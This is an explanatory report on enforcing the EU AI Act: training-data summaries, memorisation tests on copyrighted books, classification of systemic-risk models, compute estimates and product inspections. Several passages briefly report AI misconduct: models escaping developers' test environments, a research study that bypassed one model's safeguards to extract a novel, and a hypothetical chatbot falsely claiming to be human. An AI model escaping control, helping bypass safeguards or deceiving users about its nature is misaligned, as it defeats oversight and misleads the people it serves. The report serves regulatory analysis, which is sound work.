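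Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act regulates models on the EU market, and a model that escapes from a developer's test environment may not be on the market yet. This problem does not affect the summary of training content, which a provider must supply only once the model is on sale or available for download.

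Much less is known about the answers to the copyright questions. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal proceeding over a missing summary. The requests may still have had an effect, because a company can respond to one by publishing the summary without announcing it.

### The official summary template

Providers must use the Commission's template for the summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the template's three parts. The provider first identifies itself and the model, and gives the types of training content (text, images, audio or video) and the approximate amount of each. It then lists its sources, including public and private datasets, scraped web pages, data from its own users and synthetic data. Finally, it explains how it dealt with copyright and removed illegal content.

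The section on web scraping is the most useful to a copyright holder. A provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the period of collection, describe the content and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies only have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each scraped two million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000. A novelist whose work appears only on a little-visited website might not find that site on either list.

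The provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, both on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If training continues on new data, the provider must update the summary at least every six months. One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for all of them.

The Commission says it weighed transparency against trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the result. The organisation had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the template accepts broad ranges. Even a correctly completed form may therefore not show how much of the training data came from books.

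### What developers have disclosed

For most of the first year, the largest developers published no summaries of their training data. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported only four providers with summaries, all of them with small or open-source models.

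The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has followed the summaries since then. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the situation on 7 August. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have them too.

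The requests may have caused part of this increase, but the totals can't show how much. Some of the new summaries are for models that came out after August. Twelve of the 16 summaries not yet graded are Microsoft's, including several for old, small models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. Some may have been online earlier without the lab finding them.

The number of missing summaries is also uncertain and may be above or below 46. The lab lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as missing a summary, although GPT-5.6 Luna has one. If Sol derives from Luna and its training data didn't change, Luna's summary could lawfully cover both. The list also contains no Chinese models, even though the lab said in August that it could not find summaries from Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei.

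The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed. Transparency means that the information is clear, comprehensive and sufficient, and usefulness means that people can use it to exercise their rights. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
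| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades went mainly to small European developers, so the form is evidently manageable without a large legal department. Some of these developers may find it easier because they chose openly documented data. The grades are the judgement of researchers who want more disclosure, and a D is not a finding that a provider broke the law.

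In August the lab found no provider that had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Each version covers a different period, so readers can't check which pages a model was trained on. Some companies, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, and a website owner can't block a crawler without knowing its name.

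The wording was often vague as well. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a technique to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Google covered a family of models in one document despite significant differences in their training. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation.

Better forms would not solve everything. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a good list of sources hides the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. A list might show that a developer used a web archive, but not why it kept some pages and discarded others.

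The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. It also will not settle individual copyright disputes, so authors must go to a national court and prove both that the developer used their work and that the use infringed their rights.

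### What a test for memorised books could add

Testing the model can provide some of the evidence that a summary lacks. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and a tester can check for this by giving the model the beginning of a passage and seeing whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They took books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training, and divided them into overlapping 100-token passages. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

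With open weights, they could calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token, instead of generating the passage thousands of times. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, it will reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token, it will succeed about six times in ten. A model not trained on the passage would almost never assign such high probabilities to 50 correct tokens in a row, unless the text was very predictable, like a standard licence or a list of numbers.

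Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of similar size, had memorised 4.4% of it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the books tested, including only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so a model can memorise much of a book without being near the frontier. But smaller models generally memorise less, so the test would find less memorised text in many ordinary models.

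Closed models are harder to test because outsiders usually can't see the probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) instead repeatedly asked four commercial models to continue the first Harry Potter book. They recovered 76.8% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass the models' safeguards. They had to use a trick to bypass Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, and then recovered 95.8%. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%, so its low score may reflect its refusals more than what its weights contain.

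If a model reproduces most of a novel that fits none of the sources in its provider's summary, the AI Office has good reason to ask where the novel came from. It can ask without taking sides in the author's dispute with the provider.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have trained on the book even if the test finds nothing, as the figure for *Sandman Slim* illustrates. Researchers chose famous books partly because many copies and quotations of them circulate online, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Books by little-known authors are therefore the least likely to show up in a test, and these authors also have the least power to investigate a developer.

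Even a strong positive result shows only that the text was in the training data. Its use may still have been lawful, because the developer may have had a licence. EU law also has an exception for text and data mining, which allows companies to copy works they have lawful access to unless the rightsholder has opted out. To decide whether this exception applies, a court has to know how the developer obtained its copy and whether there was a valid opt-out at the time, and neither can be determined from the model's output.

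The EU's highest court has yet to rule on how the exception applies to language models. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* describes a Hungarian company's case against Google as the first on generative AI and copyright to reach the court. In a non-binding opinion on the case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), takes the view that training involves copying works. He also discusses whether EU copyright law can apply to training that took place outside the EU, which matters for most large developers.

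Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles. A memorisation test might have shown that it had, though such a test would have been less likely to succeed with short news articles than with Harry Potter.

### The AI Office's staff and technical capacity

Anyone with suitable hardware and some technical skill can run a memorisation test on downloaded weights. Checking dozens of companies' answers and testing closed models takes more people. Published figures for the AI Office's size differ because they were given at different times and count different things. The European Commission reports more than 125 staff on the Office's page, in six units whose work includes regulation, robotics and health. Virkkunen later gave a total of more than 140, including over 40 in the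 AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The Office is also recruiting 40 contract staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and paralegals. The news site Forkast expects this to bring the total to about 165, which seems to be based on the older figure of 125. Adding 40 to 140 would give about 180.

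Estimates of how many staff the Office needs are higher, but not directly comparable. In European Business Review, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act argued that two units, A2 and A3, should have over 200 staff combined by the end of the following year. The MEP expected the most advanced models to need most of the capacity. Pour Demain recommended 160 staff by 2030, also for only part of the Office.

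Pay is only one reason the AI Office struggles to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, who says that Europe has few suitable experts and that many go to the United States for higher pay. Others prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels.

The Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Some technical experience also exists elsewhere in the EU's institutions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which are among the most advanced models, in September, as Cornelißen notes.

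In a November open letter, which Uuk summarises, three organisations, including Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as their use of computing power and their test results. The letter concerned the most advanced models. For ordinary models, the AI Office could start with the less demanding task of reading and grading training-data summaries, as an academic lab has already done for 64 of them. Unlike the lab, the Office can require a provider to fill the gaps.

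## Deciding whether an unclassified model poses systemic risk

Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, the AI Office can demand access to study that risk. The Office has no equally clear power to test a model to find out whether it should be classified that way. This matters most for closed models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because the law doesn't presume that they have high-impact capabilities and outsiders can't download them to check.

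### What the provider must report

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. This period can start before training. Developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total amount before the main training run and to give notice if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

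A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting training compute throughout the model's development, because later training adds to the same total. A model can therefore enter the systemic-risk class after its release, for instance if the provider gives it extensive additional training to improve its reasoning.

The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

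The provider can argue in its notification that its model should, exceptionally, not be classified as posing systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. This might work for a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a disappointing model. Pointing to excellent safeguards will not work, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

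The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, it treats the model as an ordinary one despite its training compute, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification from the provider. If the provider should have notified the Commission but didn't, the Commission can fine it, and the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model that never met that condition if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The duties then start when the provider learns of the decision.

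The criteria for equivalence in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute and the types of input and output. The Commission must also consider evaluations of the model's capabilities, its autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

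*Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so there is no fixed score that a model must reach. Even so, the European Commission says in its FAQ that a single criterion, such as a model's autonomy or use of tools, can be decisive.

It is less clear whether popularity alone could justify designation. A modest model inside a widely used office program could easily reach 10,000 business users. The Act allows designation for equivalent "impact", and the European Commission wrote in 2025 that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach. But the Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a modest model lacks by definition, so a provider designated only for its customer numbers would have a good argument against the designation in court.

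Six months after a designation based on Annex XIII, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The provider can ask again six months after each refusal. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to challenge it in court.

### The scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel may rely on information it has gathered itself, for example by testing an open-weight model on its members' own computers.

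The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to support an alert, which means at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, request measures from the provider or close the alert without acting.

Most of the panel's members are academics, according to the European Commission, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. The Commission appointed them only in June 2026. On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. In early November, the Commission's page on the panel mentioned no alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the rules on what it must publish cover its opinions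 and recommendations but don't mention alerts.

### The missing public list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, 16 months after the rules for these models began to apply. The Act sets no deadline for the first version.

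A list would help businesses find out which rules apply to a model they use. It would also let outsiders notice a model that seems to be missing. But a model that isn't on the list could still be classified as posing systemic risk, because classification doesn't depend on notification.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Without a list, outsiders can often estimate training compute themselves. The rule of thumb used earlier is C = 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

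For models with a "mixture of experts" design, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token. The inputs are the developers' own figures.

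| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | About a third |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Just under a third |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times as much |

Whether DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the threshold depends on whether the estimate uses active or total parameters. With all 671 billion parameters, the estimate would be 6.0 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines give the formula with total parameters only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token. For other designs, providers must base the estimate on the operations the model actually performs, which supports using active parameters.

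The guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it, as in one of the guidelines' examples, the result is 5.0 × 10^24 operations. Both methods put the model below the threshold, and their estimates would agree if the chips achieved about a third of their peak speed, which is plausible.

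The formula leaves out later training and the generation of unpublished synthetic data, which also count towards 10^25 FLOP even if the developer discards some of the data. These would change the result only if they took a lot of computing. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model of Kimi K2's size would have to generate roughly 110 trillion tokens, seven times its whole training set, to bring its total to 10^25 FLOP. Training on more data would take fewer tokens, as a model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 52 trillion.

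These estimates depend on what developers choose to publish. Erben, Negele and colleagues noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training. They suggested checking providers' figures by comparing the results of the two methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

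### Is compute a good guide to capability?

In a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best available proxy. Research on "scaling laws" has found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training, and regulators can check it without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, a threshold also places the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them.

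They also warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although Meta had used more than 11 times as much compute. Yet of the two models, the Act presumes that only Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk.

Another reason is that the same reasoning model may solve harder problems if it has more time to work through them before it answers. The extra computation does not count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because it takes place after training.

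Distillation is also a problem, because the compute used to train the parent model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then uses its answers to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the smaller model's main training takes only 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This fits the Act's definition but requires raising the threshold as the field grows. Compute works well as a first filter, but low compute is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

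### Classifying models by what they can do

The alternative is to test capabilities directly, which the Act already allows because compute only creates a presumption. According to the European Commission (2025), the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 who worked on how to categorise general-purpose models and when they might pose systemic risks. The experts produced six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Another proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and two more deal with safety benchmarks and a model's reach.

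None of these studies is official policy, and the JRC's editors say that many of the problems still have no widely accepted solution. "Most advanced" is relative, so the threshold would have to change whenever a much better model came out. Providers would also have a reason to want low scores. A company could test its model without tools, or give it too little time, and truthfully report a poor result. A regulator that relied on capability tests would therefore need to run some of them itself, which requires access to the model.

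### Moves to change the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation by the Council and Parliament. Under Article 51, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can also update Annex XIII by delegated act. In its 2025 answers on general-purpose models, the Commission mentioned changing the figure and adding other thresholds as possibilities.

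The European Commission has not prioritized work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document had "de-prioritized" them. Lexis+, reporting on the same list of priorities, was unsure whether this ruled out adoption in 2026. The criteria in Annex XIII still apply, but without more precise rules on how to use them.

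A higher compute threshold would make the AI Office's access problem worse. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, for example, models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Unless those models were classified as posing systemic risk on other grounds, the Office would lose its clearest power to test them for it.

### The gap in Article 92(1)(b)

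In the text published by the European Commission, Article 92(1)(b) covers only models already classified as posing systemic risk. For models above 10^25 FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk normally settles the classification. Below that threshold, the Office may need test results to show that a model belongs in the class, but it may have to show this before it can demand access to run the test.

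Brackwater, the invented company from the earlier example, sells a closed model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose a security researcher finds that the model can discover serious software flaws almost as well as the most advanced models, perhaps because Brackwater distilled it from one of them. Brackwater hasn't notified the Commission, since the model's training compute is a tenth of the threshold, and the Commission hasn't designated the model. The AI Office would like to know what else the model can do.

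The Office could argue that the model is already in the class, because Article 51 includes any model with high-impact capabilities, with or without a decision. But Brackwater would reply that the Office is assuming what it wants to prove, and a court might well agree. The July 2026 procedural rules don't help the Office, because the European Commission ties access under those rules to the purposes in Article 92(1).

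### Public access and requests for information

The Office can begin by using the model as a customer. Nothing in the Act prevents officials from opening an account, and the Commission can base a designation on public evidence. The Commission's right to gather such evidence is fairly settled, but the evidence may be poor because Brackwater's filters may block questions about hacking, its terms of use may forbid such tests, and Brackwater can close the account if it notices them.

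These obstacles mostly disappear when a model's weights are open, because the Office can download and test the model freely. The gap in Article 92(1)(b) therefore hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public. US government testers have already examined models from both developers without any comparable legal power.

The AI Office can also request information, either for its own monitoring or because the scientific panel asks it to. A third of the panel's members (20 if the panel is full) must support the panel's request, and only a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task, can submit it. The panel doesn't appoint its own rapporteurs, and the Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

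These powers are also settled, but it is less certain what the Office can obtain by using them. Brackwater must answer questions about its compute and hand over any relevant test results it has, but it never had to test its model's hacking ability. The Office probably can't use a request for "information" to make Brackwater run a new test, although the Act doesn't explicitly rule this out. The Office may therefore learn a lot about how Brackwater built the model and still not know what the model can do.

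### A compliance evaluation of the duty to notify

Article 92(1)(a) is a more forceful option because it allows the Office to evaluate compliance with any of a provider's obligations under the Act, arguably including the duty to notify under Article 52. If so, the Office could test Brackwater's model to find out whether the company should have notified the Office about it.

The argument is strong if the dispute is about compute. Suppose Brackwater's records suggest 9 × 10^24 FLOP but have unexplained gaps. The Office could then seek access to check, for instance, whether the model is larger than Brackwater claims. This would only partly settle the dispute, because the weights show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

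The argument is much weaker if the dispute is about capability. Under Article 52, the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities in general, which would favour the Office. But the Commission says in its guidelines that, until it adopts a delegated act with other criteria, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty. Brackwater is far below 10^25 FLOP, so on the Commission's reading it has no duty to notify and there is no breach to investigate. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them and would need a good reason to depart from them.

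The Commission could remove this obstacle with a delegated act setting a benchmark score that also triggered notification. The Office could then test whether a model had reached that score. The work the Commission put aside in February might therefore have given it a firmer legal basis for testing models below the compute threshold.

### Testing after an alert

A qualified alert may also allow the Commission to evaluate an unclassified model. Article 90 lets the panel warn the Office that a model may meet the conditions for the systemic-risk class, and then lets the Commission use "the powers laid down in this Section for the purpose of assessing the matter". That section includes Article 92, which covers evaluations. The matter to assess would be whether the model belongs in the class, so it would be odd if the Commission could use these powers only after settling that question. *The Scientific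 Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, takes this view and lists evaluations among the powers that an alert makes available.

The wording also supports the opposite view. Each power in the section has its own conditions, and Article 90 doesn't clearly override them. Article 92(1)(b) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, not alerts that a model may belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 90 also requires every alert to name a contact at the provider of the model "with systemic risk", as if the model's status were already known.

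The regulation on the panel gives some support to the broader reading, because it requires the Office to consider an evaluation after either kind of alert. But a regulation that implements the Act can't give the Commission a power that the Act doesn't. The broader reading better explains why the panel can warn about unclassified models at all, though no court has confirmed it.

### Designating first and testing later

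The Commission could also designate Brackwater's model first and evaluate it afterwards, since Article 52 doesn't require an evaluation before designation. It could base the designation on the researcher's findings, its own tests as a customer and the company's answers. Article 92(1)(b) would then clearly apply, and the Office could demand deeper access.

The Commission has the power to designate the model as posing systemic risk, but it is unclear how much evidence it needs. One researcher's results on software flaws may be too little for an overall assessment under Annex XIII. Designation would also impose all the extra duties on Brackwater before the deeper test had shown whether they were justified. If the test found nothing alarming, the company could use the result to request a reassessment, but only six months after designation.

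The AI Office may prefer to avoid these arguments by asking Brackwater for voluntary access, since it prefers talks to formal powers. Brackwater would have a reason to agree if it believed its model was less capable than the researcher had suggested. The Office would most want to test a company that suspected the researcher was right, but such a company would have more to lose by agreeing.

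## EU inspection of products built on a developer's own model

If Brackwater builds its own chatbot app on its model, the AI Office can investigate the app under a separate set of powers, which don't depend on systemic risk or on gaps in the model's paperwork. It can demand documents, order access to the app and enter Brackwater's offices in the EU. But it can use these powers only to enforce the rules for products, and few of those rules apply to an ordinary chatbot in 2026.

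The powers come mainly from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The full text of the amendments is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Which products the AI Office supervises

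National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, supervise most AI systems. Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems.

The first group consists of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise these. The Omnibus excludes national authorities from supervising them and adds systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. Without the second change, a company could avoid the AI Office by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the system.

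National supervisors keep four kinds of system from this group:

- systems related to products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys, medical devices and machinery
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- high-risk systems used in the administration of justice, for example to help judges apply the law

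The second group is AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, reserves this status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These systems are covered no matter who made the model, and the four exceptions don't apply. ChatGPT became the first chatbot with this status on 31 August 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had until the end of November to comply with the DSA's stricter rules.

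The AI Office's exclusive role covers providers but generally not their customers. If a Danish school uses Brackwater's app, the Danish authority still supervises the school's own duties.

### Requests for information and orders for access

The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone can make through the public form. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before it opens a formal investigation, but it can use its other powers earlier.

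Article 75a allows a company to ignore a simple request for information, which model providers could not do with the requests sent to them in August 2026. Any answer the company gives must be correct and not misleading. The company must answer a request made by decision, but it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain the system and preserve relevant data. It can do this without first finding that other information is insufficient, a finding it must make before evaluating an ordinary model under Article 92. The Office can also use the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, which lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity. An official could subscribe to a chatbot like any other customer, so the company would have little chance to adapt the chatbot's behaviour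 to the test.

The extent of this access is less clear. The procedural rules for model evaluations mention model weights, while Article 75a mentions only access to "AI systems". The AI Office could argue that a system includes its model, but a company might contest this. For high-risk systems, the Act gives authorities access to the training and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

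### Inspections

Officials can inspect a company remotely or on site. They may enter its business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question its staff, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If a company has no premises in the EU, they can inspect it only remotely under these rules. The rules for models do not let officials enter a building.

The AI Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and inform the national authority beforehand. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, calling in the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

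National authorities can also investigate on the AI Office's behalf, which would help if the office under investigation is far from Brussels or its staff work in a language few AI Office officials speak.

### Commitments, costs and penalties

A company under investigation can offer to commit to changing its product. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can make this commitment binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitment, or the decision relied on incomplete or false information from the company.

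Otherwise, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and can then formally decide that the company has broken the rules. It can order changes or withdraw the product, but must notify a country's national authority before restricting a product there. It must also publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, naming the company.

Article 75c refers to the Act's general scale of fines. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI-generated content. The second limit also covers most other violations. The maximum for incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%.

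The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. If Brackwater has 120 employees and a turnover of €40 million, it counts as medium-sized, so its maximum fine for failing to mark its chatbot's output is €1.2 million. For an incomplete file on its model, the maximum is still €15 million. This is odd, because a missing label can mislead the public directly, while a missing test score mainly affects regulators and other developers.

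The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties on a company that, for example, refuses an inspection, ignores a compulsory request or breaks a binding commitment. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €5,500 a day for Brackwater. (Article 75c is clumsily worded and could also be read as 5% of annual turnover per day, but for Brackwater that would be €2 million a day, which would hardly be "proportionate", as the same sentence requires.) The rules for models contain no daily penalties.

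The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its work on violations, including staff and technical resources. For a small company, the bill for a long technical investigation could be a substantial part of the total cost.

The time limit for fines is five years, as it is for models. Under a draft of the detailed rules, investigative steps could restart this period, and only a company's outside advisers could see the AI Office's file (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

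### The two routes compared

| | Model route (Articles 91–93 and 101) | Product route (Articles 75–75d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | For an evaluation of an ordinary model: insufficient information to assess compliance | For access or an inspection: supervision of the product rules; for a formal investigation: reasonable grounds to suspect a violation |
| Object tested | The model | The finished product, including its interface and filters |
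| Main duties for an ordinary model or chatbot | Documentation, information for downstream developers, copyright policy, training-data summary | Telling users that they are dealing with an AI, marking AI-generated content, avoiding banned practices |
| Access | Can include an API, internal access, source code and weights | The AI system and company records; remote and on-site inspections; source code of high-risk systems under strict conditions |
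| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7% for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other violations; the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

### An inspection of Brackwater's chatbot

Suppose Brackwater launched a homework app in May 2026 in which a character called Marta answers pupils' questions. A Danish parent complains to the AI Office that Marta claims to be a retired teacher. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

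An official subscribes under a cover identity and asks Marta in 100 conversations whether she is human. She says yes in 30 of them, and the only notice that she is an AI is in the terms of use. The AI Office sends Brackwater a simple request for its design documents. The company is not required to answer and does not. The AI Office then issues a decision that requires the documents and sets a daily penalty for delay. If Brackwater sends them 40 days late, it could owe up to about €220,000. The company finally offers to put a permanent notice on the screen and stop Marta from claiming to be human, and the AI Office makes both commitments binding.

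The AI Office could also check whether the app marks its text as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Because the app was on the market before 2 August 2026, Brackwater had until 2 December to comply.

If Brackwater added an image editor based on its own general-purpose model, the editor would also be subject to the ban on nudification tools, which began to apply on 2 December. Even if Brackwater never intended the editor to undress people, it would violate the ban if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and Brackwater had no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Testers could try to get around the editor's filters, using photos of consenting adults, and ask how the company has dealt with reported misuse. This is one of the few cases in which the Act requires an ordinary model's developer to have working safeguards.

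The same amendment bans tools that generate child sexual abuse material. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming if national law allows it.

The AI Office could not use an inspection to make Brackwater improve the app's Lithuanian or test its hacking ability, because no rule for ordinary chatbots requires either. The Office would also have to address the test scores missing from the model's documentation through the procedure for models, rather than by inspecting the app.

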